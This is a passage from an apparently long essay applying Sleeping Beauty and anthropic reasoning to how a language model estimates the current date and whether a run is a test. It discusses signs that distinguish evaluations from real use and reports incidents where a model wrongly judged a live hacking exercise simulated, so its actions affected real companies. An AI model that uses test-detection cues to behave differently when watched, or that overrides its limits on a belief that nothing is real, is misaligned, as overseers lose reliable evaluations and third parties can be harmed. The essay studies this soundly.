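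Repeating the experiment also dilutes the class. Bostrom calculates that if Beauty goes through the experiment in two successive weeks and can't tell which week it is, her credence that this week's coin landed heads should be 5/12, and that it approaches 1/3 as the number of weeks grows. The same happens if a company releases a second model whose deployment is equally likely to last 12 or 36 months, independently of the first. The first model's share of all the runs is 1/2 if both deployments are the same length, 1/4 if only its own is short, and 3/4 if only its own is long. These four cases were equally likely, so its credence that its deployment is long is the sum of its shares in the two cases where that is true, divided by the sum of its shares in all four, which is (3/4 + 1/2) / 2 = 5/8. With many such models, this credence approaches 3/4.

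Companies often retire a model because customers have moved to its successor, and including this detail can produce exactly SIA's answer. Suppose that if this model lasts only 12 months, its successor takes over all its traffic for the other 24, and that the reference class contains only the two models' runs. There are then 36 months of runs whether this model's deployment is short or long. This model accounts for a third of them if its deployment is short and all of them if it is long, so the credence in a long deployment is 3/4. Once the run learns that it is in the first year, the credence is 1/2, because first-year runs make up a third of the total in both cases.

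Adding outsiders to the reference class doesn't always move the credence towards 3/4. If a slump caused the long deployment and also tripled the service life of every other model, this model's share of all runs would be the same in both worlds. A reference class containing only models would then leave the credence at 1/2, but adding the world's human population would again move it towards 3/4.

Choosing the reference class is therefore a serious problem for SSA. Bostrom compares it to choosing a prior in statistics, where reasonable people can differ. Neal objects that a prior expresses opinions about the world, whereas deciding whether apes or computers count as observers is at most an ethical judgement, and shouldn't affect whether we think our descendants will settle the galaxy. It would be just as strange for a model's estimate of the date to depend on whether it counts other companies'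 models as observers.

Neal's companions limit the choice of reference class. Two observers who share their information will agree under SSA only if they use the same reference class and it includes both of them. So the class can't contain only this model's runs if a run has a companion, such as the monitor or a user who is equally unsure how long the model will stay in service. A class wide enough to include everyone a run might talk to will usually contain far more outsiders than runs and so bring SSA close to SIA.

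### Conditioning on the whole prompt

Neal's own proposal does not use a reference class. Under full non-indexical conditioning, a person takes account of everything she knows, including her most trivial memories, except the fact that the memories are hers. Her evidence is therefore that *someone* has exactly these memories.

Neal imagines that you and an unknown number of other volunteers, anywhere from 1 to 20, toss coins in separate rooms, and that you record heads, tails, tails. If you knew only that some volunteer recorded this sequence, the probability of that evidence would rise with the number of volunteers but level off, since among 20 people somebody is quite likely to get it. But you also know that a volunteer with your hair colour, your school and your opinion of rice pudding recorded it. These trivial details matter because each volunteer has only a minute chance of fitting them,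 so the chance that somebody does is almost exactly proportional to the number of volunteers. Twenty volunteers are then 20 times as probable as one. You would reach the same conclusion by treating yourself as one of the people whom the experimenters might have recruited.

The same reasoning applies to Sleeping Beauty. Her wakings may differ in small details, such as whether a fly crawls up or down the wall. Two wakings give twice as many chances as one for somebody to have exactly the experiences Beauty is having, so her credence in heads should be 1/3.

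For a language model, the corresponding evidence is that some run gets exactly this prompt. Suppose that each run has a chance *p* of getting it, independently of the others and regardless of the month. The chance that none of *n* runs gets it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The short deployment has 12 million runs and the long one has 36 million. The next table shows how strong the prompt is as evidence for the long deployment.

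| Chance that a given run gets this prompt | Some run gets it, 12 months | Some run gets it, 36 months | Ratio | Credence in the long deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.0119 | 0.0354 | 2.96 | 0.748 |
| One in 100 million | 0.113 | 0.302 | 2.67 | 0.728 |
| One in 10 million | 0.699 | 0.973 | 1.39 | 0.582 |
| One in a million | 0.99999 | almost exactly 1 | 1.00 | 0.500 |

A rare prompt favours the long deployment by almost 3 to 1, as under SIA, but a common one hardly favours it. For example, if each run has a one-in-a-million chance of getting the prompt, about 12 runs would get it even in the short deployment, so the prompt is nearly certain to appear in either deployment.

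Meacham's rule gives the same figures, although he and Neal defend opposite answers to the original puzzle. Both keep every world in which someone has your evidence and drop the rest. Their answers differ because Meacham applies this to wakings that are exactly alike, while Neal denies that real wakings ever are. Meacham accepts that his answer changes when the wakings differ. In his counterpart to Technicolor Beauty, with black and white rooms instead of coloured paper, his rule gives heads a credence of 1/2 before Beauty opens her eyes and 1/3 after she sees either colour. He also admits that his rule can favour worlds that contain a brain in a vat for every experience you might have next, but thinks this matters only for people with very unusual opinions. The effect is routine for a model, since a longer deployment contains more of the prompts it might have received.

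Most prompts are unlikely to occur in more than one run. If a message has 30 words and the writer had only four reasonable choices for each, there are about 10¹⁸ possible messages, so two of the 36 million runs are very unlikely to get the same one. This holds even when a developer adds fixed instructions, because the e-mail or document that follows them still varies. The exceptions are very short messages, such as a greeting or one word to translate, and automatic tests that repeatedly send identical text.

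If SSA's reference class includes only this model's runs, the credence stays at 1/2 however rare the prompt is. On average, a fraction *p* of the runs receives the prompt in both deployments, so a random run is equally likely to have it in either one. Neither Meacham's rule nor Neal's supports a credence of 1/2 for ordinary prompts, so a halfer who wants that figure has to defend the narrow reference class.

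Neal's method has its own difficulty with common prompts. Models usually choose each word of their output partly at random. Suppose a run with a one-in-a-million prompt begins its reply with a sentence it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing. The prompt and the sentence together have a chance of one in a billion, so by this method the run's credence in the long deployment should rise from 1/2 to about 3/4. Any other equally unlikely sentence would have raised it as much. A run that knows this can predict the rise before writing anything, even though the choice of words has nothing to do with how long the model stays in service.

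Dorr's *A challenge for halfers* uses the weather to make the objection that Titelbaum made with coloured paper. The objection also applies to this run. Under SIA, the credence is 3/4 before and after the sentence. Neal assumes that observers with identical memories are too improbable to matter, but this assumption fails for common prompts. The best response is to use the same credence of 3/4 for common prompts that his method gives for other prompts.

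### White's challenge to thirders

White (2006), in *The generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, uses the same kind of formula against the thirder. In his version, a device has a chance *c* of waking Beauty each time the experimenters switch it on. They switch it on once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. If *c* is 1, this is the original problem. If *c* is smaller, Beauty might sleep through the whole experiment, so when she wakes she learns something that even a halfer must take into account, namely that she is awake at least once. The chance of this is *c* if the coin landed heads and 1 − (1 − *c*)² if it landed tails. Conditionalizing on it gives a credence in heads of

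*c* / (*c* + 1 − (1 − *c*)²) = 1 / (3 − *c*)

This probability is 1/2 when *c* is 1 and approaches 1/3 as *c* approaches zero. The thirder's answer is 1/3 for every value of *c*, because neither step of Elga's argument depends on how reliable the device is. White finds this unacceptable, because learning that she is awake at least once is stronger evidence for tails when *c* is small.

White strengthens the point with a case in which the device has a 10% chance of working and the experimenters switch it on on each of 25 days if the coin lands tails. Beauty then has a 93% chance of waking at least once after tails, against 10% after heads. With a perfect device, she would be certain to wake in either case. A thirder's credence in heads is 1/26 with either device, but White thinks such a large difference in the evidence should affect it.

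Thirders can answer that Beauty learns that she is awake *now*, as well as that she is awake at least once. Each time the experimenters switch on the device, it has chance *c* of waking her, and they switch it on twice as many times after tails as after heads. A weaker device lowers the expected number of wakings after heads and after tails by the same factor, so the ratio of tails wakings to heads wakings stays at two to one. White's formula leaves out the information that she is awake now. This is justified only if that information is irrelevant to how the coin landed, which thirders deny.

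Horgan (2007), in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, defends 1/3 against White without starting from Beauty's credence on Sunday. In Horgan's earlier version, as White describes it, Beauty first gives equal probability to the four combinations of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday. She then rules out heads on Tuesday, because she would not be awake, and gives the other three 1/3 each. The value of *c* doesn't affect the result. This approach suits a run, which has no earlier credence to start from.

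White's challenge shows that the thirder's answer needs more than the evidence that a certain experience occurs at least once. But for most uses of a model, halfers and thirders end up with nearly the same credence. White's method gives the figures in the last table if "some run gets this prompt" replaces "Beauty is awake at least once". For a prompt that each run has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting, a halfer who follows White has a credence of 0.748 in the long deployment, and a thirder has 0.75.

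## How evidence in the prompt should change the estimate

The schedule of runs and the rules for weighing worlds give a model a credence for each date before it considers what the prompt contains. Most prompts contain something that fits some dates better than others. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for combining prior credences with evidence, takes this into account in three steps:

1. Start with the prior credence in each date, P(*t*). If the schedule is known, this is the share of the model's runs at that date.
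2. Estimate the likelihood of the prompt at each date, P(prompt | *t*), which is the chance that a run at that date gets this prompt.
3. Multiply the two figures for each date, then divide each product by the sum of all of them so that the results add up to 1. These are the posterior credences.

As before, "prior" refers to the order of the reasoning. The calculation still counts runs, but only those that get this prompt.

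The model in the earlier example is released 8 months after its cutoff, and 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its runs fall in the four quarters after release. A user pastes in an error message from version 9 of a software library. The newest version in the training data was 7, and a new one has come out about every six months, so version 9 probably appeared about a year after the cutoff and then took time to spread. If questions about the library are equally common in every quarter, the model might reason as follows.

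| Quarter after release | Prior | Chance that a question about the library involves version 9 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.18 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.49 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.30 |

The mean date moves from 12.5 to 15.7 months after the cutoff. Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so the calculation doesn't require knowing how often people ask about the library. The first quarter still has a small probability because the library's developers may have worked faster than usual.

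### Which evidence to trust

Good evidence of the date is much more likely to appear at some dates than at others, and is hard to produce at the wrong date. The table lists the evidence roughly from most to least useful.

| Evidence | What it supports if genuine | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Search results, or a clock on an independent server | The date, or a recent lower limit | A tester can simulate both, but search results have to agree in many details |
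| A date in the operator's system prompt | The exact date | Anyone can invent one in a single line or forget to update it |
| Timestamps on many files | A date no earlier than the newest file | One command can change them, and a computer's clock may be wrong |
| Software versions | A lower limit, accurate to some months | Some suppliers use their own numbering |
| Unfamiliar office-holders or AI models | A lower limit, often a vague one | Stories and forecasts contain made-up names |
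| No date at all | A certain kind of use, and perhaps a slightly later date | Anyone can leave a date out |
| A question about the date | Very little about the date | Testers and curious users both ask |

Most evidence in a prompt gives only a lower limit on the present date. A prompt that contains a contract from 2019 could have been written in 2019 or any later year. The newest item therefore matters most, and older items add little, however many there are.

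Even a date that isn't the present can set a lower limit on the estimate. In a financial backtest, an analyst tests a forecasting method on a past period. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) includes prompts of this kind, which declare a date and ask for a prediction. The analyst needs to know what happened afterwards to score the answer, so the real date is later than the declared one.

Models are also sometimes run on old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes the last reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. They also did this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, using models from the GPT-5 series. Everything in such a prompt, including the date, may be genuine but two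 years old.

Incidental details are useful because a person inventing a date may not think to change them. Phelps (2026), in *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, asked several models to infer what they could about the world from their prompts alone. Claude Opus 4.7, running in a programming tool, noticed that the operating system was Linux 7.0, a higher version than any it had learned about in training. It took this as a sign of progress since its training cutoff, but said the number might be a supplier's own. Given the same request in an ordinary chat window, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated roughly when Anthropic had released Claude Haiku 4.5 from the date in Haiku's full name.

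An unfamiliar office-holder may be only weak evidence of a later date. Suppose a prime minister has a 2% chance of leaving office in any month, and a user mentions a successor the model has never heard of. The change could have come soon after the cutoff, so the mean date in the example moves only from 12.5 to 13.1 months after the cutoff. A new president whose predecessor's fixed term ended 15 months after the cutoff would be much stronger evidence, because the succession would rule out nearly every earlier date.

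A missing date is mainly evidence of how someone is using the model. Chat products usually supply a date, so a prompt without one probably came from a developer's program or a test. A missing date can also favour later dates if chat users move to newer models faster than developers do. For example, if the share of runs without a date rises from 20% in the first quarter to 30%, 40% and 50% in the next three, a missing date raises the mean from 12.5 to 13.5 months.

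### A stated date 22 months after the cutoff

Suppose a system prompt gives a date 22 months after the model's training cutoff. Of every 100 runs with a stated date, 95 are genuine and five are tests with an invented date. Under the model's prior, 3% of genuine runs take place in that month. Of the test prompts, 1% name it. Should the model believe the date?

Out of 100,000 runs, 95,000 are genuine, and 2,850 of those take place in that month and state it correctly. Of the 5,000 staged runs, 50 name the same month. The date is therefore genuine in 2,850 of the 2,900 runs that state it, or about 98%. The same calculation in odds is

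(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.03 / 0.01) = 19 × 3 = 57 to 1

Suppose the model's prior puts only one in 100,000 genuine runs in that month. On that prior, about one genuine run states the date, compared with the same 50 staged runs, so the model's credence that the date is genuine should be about 2%.

Both calculations are correct, so a model can update correctly and still disbelieve a true date because its prior is wrong. Claude Opus 3 was still in service more than two years after its cutoff, so a model has no good reason to treat 22 months as nearly impossible. But a prior concentrated around the cutoff can easily do that. If the prior makes the cutoff month the most likely date and each later month 38% less likely than the one before, month 22 gets a probability of about one in 97,000. Such a prior is plausible, since *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar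 and colleagues, 2026) found that models' estimates of the current year fall within a year of the cutoff of their post-training data.

The share of staged runs matters much less than this prior. If testers staged 20% of the runs instead of 5%, a model with the 3% prior should still be 92% confident in the date. With the prior of one in 100,000, it should be only 50% confident even if testers staged one run in a thousand.

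A model can make its estimate more robust by allowing for the possibility that its prior is wrong. Suppose it assigns 90% probability to the prior of one in 100,000 being right, and 10% to models staying in service much longer than that prior implies. In the second case, 3% of genuine runs fall in month 22. The overall prior for that month is then about 0.3%, and the odds that the date is genuine become 19 × 0.3, or 5.7 to 1, a probability of about 85%.

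Without an allowance like this, search results may not help much. Suppose one in ten testers who invent a date also fake search results to match it. A matching result then raises the credence from 2% to only 16%. More results from the same source would leave it there, because a tester who fakes one can fake the rest. This may explain why, in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro mistook genuine news from 2026 for satire or a simulation.

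### Prompts that are commoner in tests

Some prompts are much more common in tests than in ordinary use. Because of this selection effect, a prompt's content is evidence about whether the model is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists signs that models use to recognise tests, including rigid formats such as multiple choice, made-up websites and questions from well-known benchmarks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks testers look for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

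Williams and colleagues measured how well such signs work by having separate copies of GPT-5.2 read whole conversations, including the replies, and classify each as a test or ordinary use. The copies identified 98.9% to 100% of the conventional tests, but also misclassified 5.38% of real conversations as tests. In many of the misclassified conversations, users were trying out the model informally or wanted help with schoolwork.

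How much a model should conclude from such a sign depends on how common tests are. If one run in five is a test, the sign raises the probability of a test from 20% to 82%. If one run in a hundred is a test, the sign raises that probability only to about 16%. Outsiders rarely see how many internal runs developers do, but the number can be very large. After some security incidents this year, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training environments and other internal work.

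The selection effect also changes the estimated date, because tests and ordinary runs happen at different times. In the earlier example, testers ran the model 20 million times about a month before its release, and users ran it 100 million times afterwards. The mean date of all these runs is 11.6 months after the cutoff. If a prompt is 18 times as common in tests as in ordinary use, about the ratio Williams and colleagues found for their classifier's verdict, 78% of the runs that get it are tests. The mean date of the runs with that prompt is 8.2 months after the cutoff, close to the day of release. If outside researchers keep testing the model for years, the mean moves later again.

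A model can learn less from an operator's claim that a run is ordinary use. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models put the chance that they were being evaluated at 15% to 55% even when the system prompt described a real deployment. An empty system prompt produced similar or higher estimates, and text in the style of an AI researcher raised the estimates by 13% to 27%. Some suspicion was reasonable, because testers can write that system prompt as easily as operators can, and every run in this experiment was a test. The paper, however, treats any estimate far above zero as a sign that the models did not believe the system prompt.

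The same selection effect applies to questions about the date. Claude Opus 4.7 described Phelps's request as "evaluation-flavored", and Phelps was indeed testing how models reason. But the date in the prompt, 9 May 2026, came from ordinary software and was correct.

### Doubting the date and suspecting a test

As that case shows, a test prompt can still give the right date. Testers often leave the date unchanged because they want to measure something else. A model's credence that it is being tested therefore has to be consistent with, but not equal to, its credence that the date is wrong.

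In the example with the stated date, suppose that 20% of all runs are tests and that testers invent the date in a quarter of them. Invented dates then appear in 5% of all runs, as before. For simplicity, assume that tests with a true date are spread over the months in the same way as ordinary use. The next table shows what the model should believe in various situations.

| Situation | Credence that it is a test | Credence that the date is invented |
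|---|---|---|
| Before reading the date | 20% | 5% |
| Date read, with a prior of 3% for that month | 17% | 2% |
| The same, and the prompt looks like a test | 79% | 8% |
| The same, and the run is certain that it is a test | 100% | 10% |
| Date read, with a prior of one in 100,000 | 98% | 98% |

With the 3% prior, even a model that is certain it is being tested should be 90% confident in the date. With the prior of one in 100,000, a model that sees no other sign of a test becomes almost certain that it is being tested. A mistaken idea of how long models stay in service can therefore make a model misjudge whether its actions have real effects.

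If only testers give false dates, the probability that a date is false can't exceed the probability of a test. A model that is 60% confident it is talking to an ordinary user can therefore be at most 40% confident that the date is false. In practice the limit is slightly higher, because real operators also make mistakes. But those mistakes usually produce dates that are too old, so they are a poor explanation for a date that seems too late.

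A model's belief about the date and its belief about whether it is being tested should not count as new evidence for each other. Suppose a model reads a late date, suspects a test, dismisses its search results because tests can contain fake ones, and then becomes surer that the date is invented. It has used the date as evidence twice. It should instead compare the complete explanations by estimating how often a genuine run, a test with a true date, and a test with an invented date would each produce everything in the prompt.

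### Why a late date is not a sign of fiction

Models are ordinarily used well after their training cutoff, so a model should expect genuine prompts to contain new names, higher version numbers and later dates. In a genuine run late in a deployment, the absence of such details would be more surprising than their presence, even though they may look made up to a model that expects the world to match its training data.

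True events can also be stranger than a cautious forecast would suggest. Willison (2026) quotes a notice in a Claude system prompt about two models that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the company suspended access to comply with American export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. These events were real, but a model trained before June might well take them for a scenario written for a test.

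Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which such a mistake contributed to real harm. Anthropic told Claude Mythos 5 that its hacking exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that built the exercise left the model connected to the internet. Early on, the model reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable if the internet was real. It then concluded that everything was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, and partly because the computers' calendars showed 2026. It never revisited this conclusion, and its actions affected real companies.

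The model had some reason to think it was in a simulation, because its instructions described one, but the calendar date gave it no further reason. A real computer nearly always shows the real date, and so does a simulated one unless somebody changes its clock. So in 2026, a clock showing 2026 is at least as likely on a real machine as on a simulated one. Only a model that thought it was probably not yet 2026 could treat that date as evidence of a simulation.

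A prior of this kind can also come from training. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* traces one Gemini model's doubts about the year largely to the example answers developers used to train it. Such a model may reason its way to disbelief in a particular case, but its reasoning starts from a habit it had before it saw any evidence in the prompt.

### When to check

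More reasoning helps when a model has overlooked something in its prompt or combined its evidence badly. It can't add evidence, and a long chain of reasoning may strengthen a mistake.

Anthropic's later analysis of the incidents shows how this can happen. When researchers showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the exercise, the model had clearly said so for only 1% of its actions. When researchers later questioned it at one point in the transcript, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, citing a "simulated clock" among its reasons. The model could reasonably start with a strong belief that it was in a simulation, but each sign of a real system should still have weakened that belief.

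Another model in the incidents investigated more, spending about 50,000 tokens on tests and deliberation. It considered whether it was in a sealed copy of the internet with a future date, and wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica. When researchers replayed this stage, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

In further replays with Claude Mythos 5, it worked better to tell the model directly, in a line added to a tool's output, that the host was live on the public internet and not a copy. The model then never carried out its original plan, although in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

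An outside check is most useful when the model is unsure how the prompt came about, the check takes little effort, and whoever wrote the prompt probably doesn't control the result. A recent headline or a reliable clock is often enough to check the date. Claude Opus 4.7 told Phelps that the date was the inference it would most like to verify because it was "cheap to verify, foundational to everything downstream".

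The third condition can fail. To test unreleased models on programming work, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tool responses. With access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and other records, the simulation became good enough that a model asked to pick out the real version chose wrongly 49.5% of the time. A model tested this way could look up the version history and find that it matched the old date in the prompt. Sources copied from the same moment count as one piece of evidence, so a model should prefer a check that doesn't depend on the material it already has.

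### What the date implies about the world

Once a model has good evidence of the date, it should also revise what it believes about the world. If a prime minister has a 2% chance of leaving office each month, the chance that the one in the training data is still in office after 22 months is 0.98²², or about 64%. The model can't infer a successor's name from the date, so it should either give the name it knows and say this is the last prime minister it has information about, or look up the current one.

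Fixed terms of office make the change much sharper. Suppose the president in the training data must leave office 18 months after the cutoff and can't stand again. A model that is 98% confident in a date 22 months after the cutoff should give at most about a 2% chance that this president is still in office. A model with the prior of one in 100,000 will be about 98% confident that the president is still in office, even though it has read the same date and knows the same law.

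## What calibration means for an estimate of the date

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. The same standard applies to a model that estimates the date. Of all the runs in which it gives 40% credence to being in the first quarter after its release, 40% should have taken place in that quarter.

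A good measure should reward a model for using its evidence as well as for being calibrated, because a model can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring its prompts. Suppose the model with the quarterly schedule from the earlier example gives the four quarters probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in every run, whatever the prompt contains. It is perfectly calibrated, because those are the shares of its runs that fall in each quarter. But it gives the same probabilities when a user pastes in an error message from a new version of a software library, which makes the first quarter very unlikely.

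### Scoring rules

A scoring rule compares a credence with the truth and assigns a penalty. Two rules are in common use:

- The Brier score is (truth − credence)², where the truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If there are several options, the penalties for all of them are added up.
- The logarithmic score, or log loss, is −ln(*c*), where *c* is the credence given to the option that turned out to be true.

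Both rules are strictly proper, which means that people can expect the lowest penalty only if they report the credence they actually have. Suppose your credence in rain is *p* and you report *q*. Your expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on your report, and the first is zero only if *q* equals *p*.

A simpler rule would set the penalty equal to the plain distance between credence and truth. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, reject this rule because it rewards overconfidence. If your credence in rain is 0.8 and you report *q*, your expected penalty is 0.8 − 0.6*q*, which is lowest when you report 1. A quiz about the date would have the same fault if it gave marks in proportion to the credence reported for the right year.

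The two proper rules differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier score for a single claim can't exceed 1, but log loss has no upper limit. Log loss is 4.6 if the model assigned the truth a credence of 0.01, and infinite if it assigned a credence of zero.

Either rule rewards using evidence. In the runs where a user asks about version 9 of the library, Bayes' theorem gave the quarters credences of about 0.02, 0.18, 0.49 and 0.30. A model that reports these has an expected log loss of 1.11 in those runs. If it reported 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, its expected loss would be 1.73.

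### One believer who answers many times

The forecaster makes one forecast a day, so there is only one natural way to count her successes. Sleeping Beauty gives the same answer once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Over many repetitions, a credence of 1/3 in heads is calibrated if we count wakings, and a credence of 1/2 is calibrated if we count experiments.

Kierland and Monton found the same split using the Brier score, and Builes's calculation follows theirs. If *h* is Beauty's credence in heads, her expected total inaccuracy is ½(1 − *h*)² + *h*². This is lowest when *h* is 1/3, where its slope, −(1 − *h*) + 2*h*, is zero. Averaging the two penalties after tails instead of adding them halves the last term. The minimum is then at 1/2, where the new slope, −(1 − *h*) + *h*, is zero. The thirder's answer therefore has the lower expected total (1/3, against 3/8 for the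 halfer's), while the halfer's has the lower expected average (1/4, against 5/18).

The Alignment Forum post *Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach* extends the result from the Brier score to every strictly proper rule. Adding the penalties gives the penalty after heads a weight of 1/2 and the penalty after tails, which is incurred twice, a weight of 1. Someone who answers once about a coin with a 1/3 chance of heads faces the same one-to-two ratio, and a strictly proper rule makes 1/3 the best report for that person. Averaging the two penalties after tails, instead of adding them, gives heads and tails equal weight.

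Kierland and Monton consider it permissible for Beauty either to want all her opinions taken together to be as accurate as possible, which favours the total, or to care only about her current opinion, which favours the average, as Builes also argues. Once someone tells her that it is Monday, only one waking is left to consider in each case, and both goals give 1/2.

They are less permissive if tails leads to a duplicate of Beauty instead of a second waking. They think she should then minimise the average, because she has no reason to make her own beliefs less accurate to make someone else's more accurate. Builes took this difference between the two stories as a reason to reject the total altogether.

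### Whether accuracy can settle the dispute

One objection to the argument for 1/3 is that being scored more often is not evidence. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and tells you that she will count your answer twice if it lands tails. You can lower your expected total penalty by reporting a credence of 1/3 in heads, but you have learned nothing that makes tails more likely. Counting the answer twice has made a proper scoring rule improper, because you no longer do best by reporting your actual credence. A thirder can reply that Beauty doesn't know which of several wakings she is in, whereas you know that you are answering once. But that reply relies on the thirder's view of evidence, so the scores give no further support for 1/3.

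A belief can also improve a person's accuracy without being reasonable, which strengthens the objection. In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Schwarz (2025) mentions someone who will lose all her knowledge of geography tonight unless she becomes confident that the moon is made of cheese. That confidence would make her beliefs more accurate overall, but she would still have no evidence for it.

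Schwarz nevertheless uses expected accuracy to defend averaging. He asks which way of changing her beliefs would look best to Beauty on Sunday. He argues that if penalties for inaccuracy are added up, remaining one person with very inaccurate beliefs is better than splitting into many people with very accurate ones, because each extra person adds a penalty. If the scores are positive rewards instead, splitting into many badly mistaken people can be better than remaining one person who is right. Averaging avoids both results. However, Schwarz also thinks that Beauty's evidence when she wakes supports a credence of 1/3. He defends 1/2 only as the best policy for someone who may be about to lose information.

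The developer of a language model can, in a sense, adopt such a policy in advance, as Sleeping Beauty can on Sunday, because training fixes how every later run will respond to a given prompt. A run itself has no such opportunity. Before release, the developer can ask which disposition would produce the most accurate estimates. Whether to add or average the errors depends on what the developer wants, and the answer need not match the evidence a run has.

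Averaging also has odd results. Ackermans (2026) points out in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* that Schwarz's method gives different answers to versions of the story that most writers treat as the same. If the experimenters erase Beauty's memory of Monday only after tails, the method gives heads a credence of 1/2. If they erase it whichever way the coin lands, as in Lewis's version, the method gives 1/3. In Elga's version, where they erase her memory of every waking, it gives 3/7. The versions differ only in what Beauty will remember on Wednesday, after the experiment.

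In a more extreme case, tails leads to a million days of waking, and Beauty learns the date at once on every day except the first two. On those two days her situation is like the original one. But the method spreads the weight of tails over all million days, which implies that on Monday she should be 99.9998% confident of heads. Ackermans repairs the method by averaging only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart, which gives 1/2 in all these cases. The repaired method still gives a different answer if she has a lucid dream before she wakes.

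Replacing accuracy with money doesn't settle the matter either. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2015) describes a game in which Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. She assumes she makes the same choice at both of her other wakings. Whichever choice that is, pressing Right now earns her $100 more than pressing Left. She therefore presses Right every time and ends up with $100 instead of the $200 she would have received by always pressing Left.

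Conitzer then adds a coin with a 99% chance of heads. Beauty plays this game if the coin lands heads, and one that simply pays $100 for each press of Left if it lands tails. If she mistakenly gives tails a credence of 99%, she presses Left every time and earns more on average than she would with the right credence, so good results are poor evidence that a credence is correct.

Builes quotes the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who had found no argument for preferring either the total or the average. Builes's own argument for the average also assumes time-slice rationality. Accuracy shows what each answer is good for, but choosing between them requires other grounds.

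### Fifty short deployments and fifty long ones

The same split appears when we check the estimates of real models. Suppose that companies release 100 models and retire 50 after 12 months and 50 after 36. People run each model a million times a month while it is in service. In each run, the model has no evidence of the date or of its service life, and it gives a credence that it is in the first year of its deployment. What credence would be calibrated?

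If we pool all the runs, 1.2 billion of the 2.4 billion fall in a model's first year of deployment, a share of 1/2. If we instead work out the share for each model and average the shares, the 50 short deployments count as 1 each and the 50 long ones as 1/3 each, which gives 2/3. The thirder and the halfer, respectively, would give these same figures for a single deployment that might last either 12 or 36 months. The Brier scores reverse between the two methods, as they do for Beauty.

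| Credence in the first year | Brier score, all runs pooled | Brier score, averaged model by model |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2/3 | 0.278 | 0.222 |

The pooled figure is more relevant to a user. To decide how far to trust a reply picked at random, a user needs to know how often replies of that kind are right. Three quarters of all replies come from models with long deployments, so those models should get three quarters of the weight. A user who talks to only one model should count only that model's runs.

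A developer who wants customers to see fewer wrong dates should also pool the runs, because each mistake affects a separate conversation. Kierland and Monton describe a similar motive in a case where Beauty may have a duplicate and each will suffer pain in proportion to her inaccuracy. They think 1/2 is the right credence, but that Beauty has an ethical reason to adopt 1/3 if she wants as little pain in the world as possible. Conitzer proves a more general result. When the payoffs of separate wakings add up and no choice affects a later waking, a thirder who judges acts by what they cause always maximises the expected total, while a halfer who judges them the same way sometimes doesn't.

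The same developer should average model by model when testing its forecasts of service life. A single decision to retire a model ended all 36 million of its runs, so together they provide only one independent test of such a forecast. The example therefore contains only 100 tests, one for each model.

A philosopher can't use either column to decide what a run should believe, because choosing a column already assumes an answer. Pooling the runs treats each run as one trial, as a thirder does, while averaging by model treats each deployment as one trial, as a halfer does. Thirders and halfers disagree less when many deployments are known to exist. *Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach* considers a Beauty who goes through the experiment many times and averages her inaccuracy over all the wakings in the series. Her best credence in heads then matches Bostrom's figures for repeated experiments,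 which move from 1/2 towards 1/3. A halfer who averages over the runs of all 100 models together likewise gets the pooled figure.

When some prompts contain a date, averaging by model requires choosing whether to average over all of a model's runs or only the undated ones. Suppose every prompt after a model's first year states the date. Both kinds of model then have 12 million undated runs. If we average over all the runs of each model, an undated run from a long deployment has a third of the weight of one from a short deployment, so an undated run's credence in a long deployment should be 1/4. If we average only over the undated runs, as Ackermans's repair suggests, it should be 1/2. Pooling the undated runs also gives 1/2.

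### Why a test on one day cannot show calibration

Suppose a researcher asks a model for the date 10,000 times on one afternoon. Every run has the same true answer, so the test covers only one date and is poor evidence of how well calibrated the model is in general.

Such a test can also favour the worse model. The table shows the log losses of three models with the same quarterly schedule. The first gives each quarter its true share, the second puts 97% on the first quarter and 1% on each of the others, and the third puts 25% on every quarter.

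| Quarter after release | Share of runs | Credences 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | Credences 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | Credences 0.25 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
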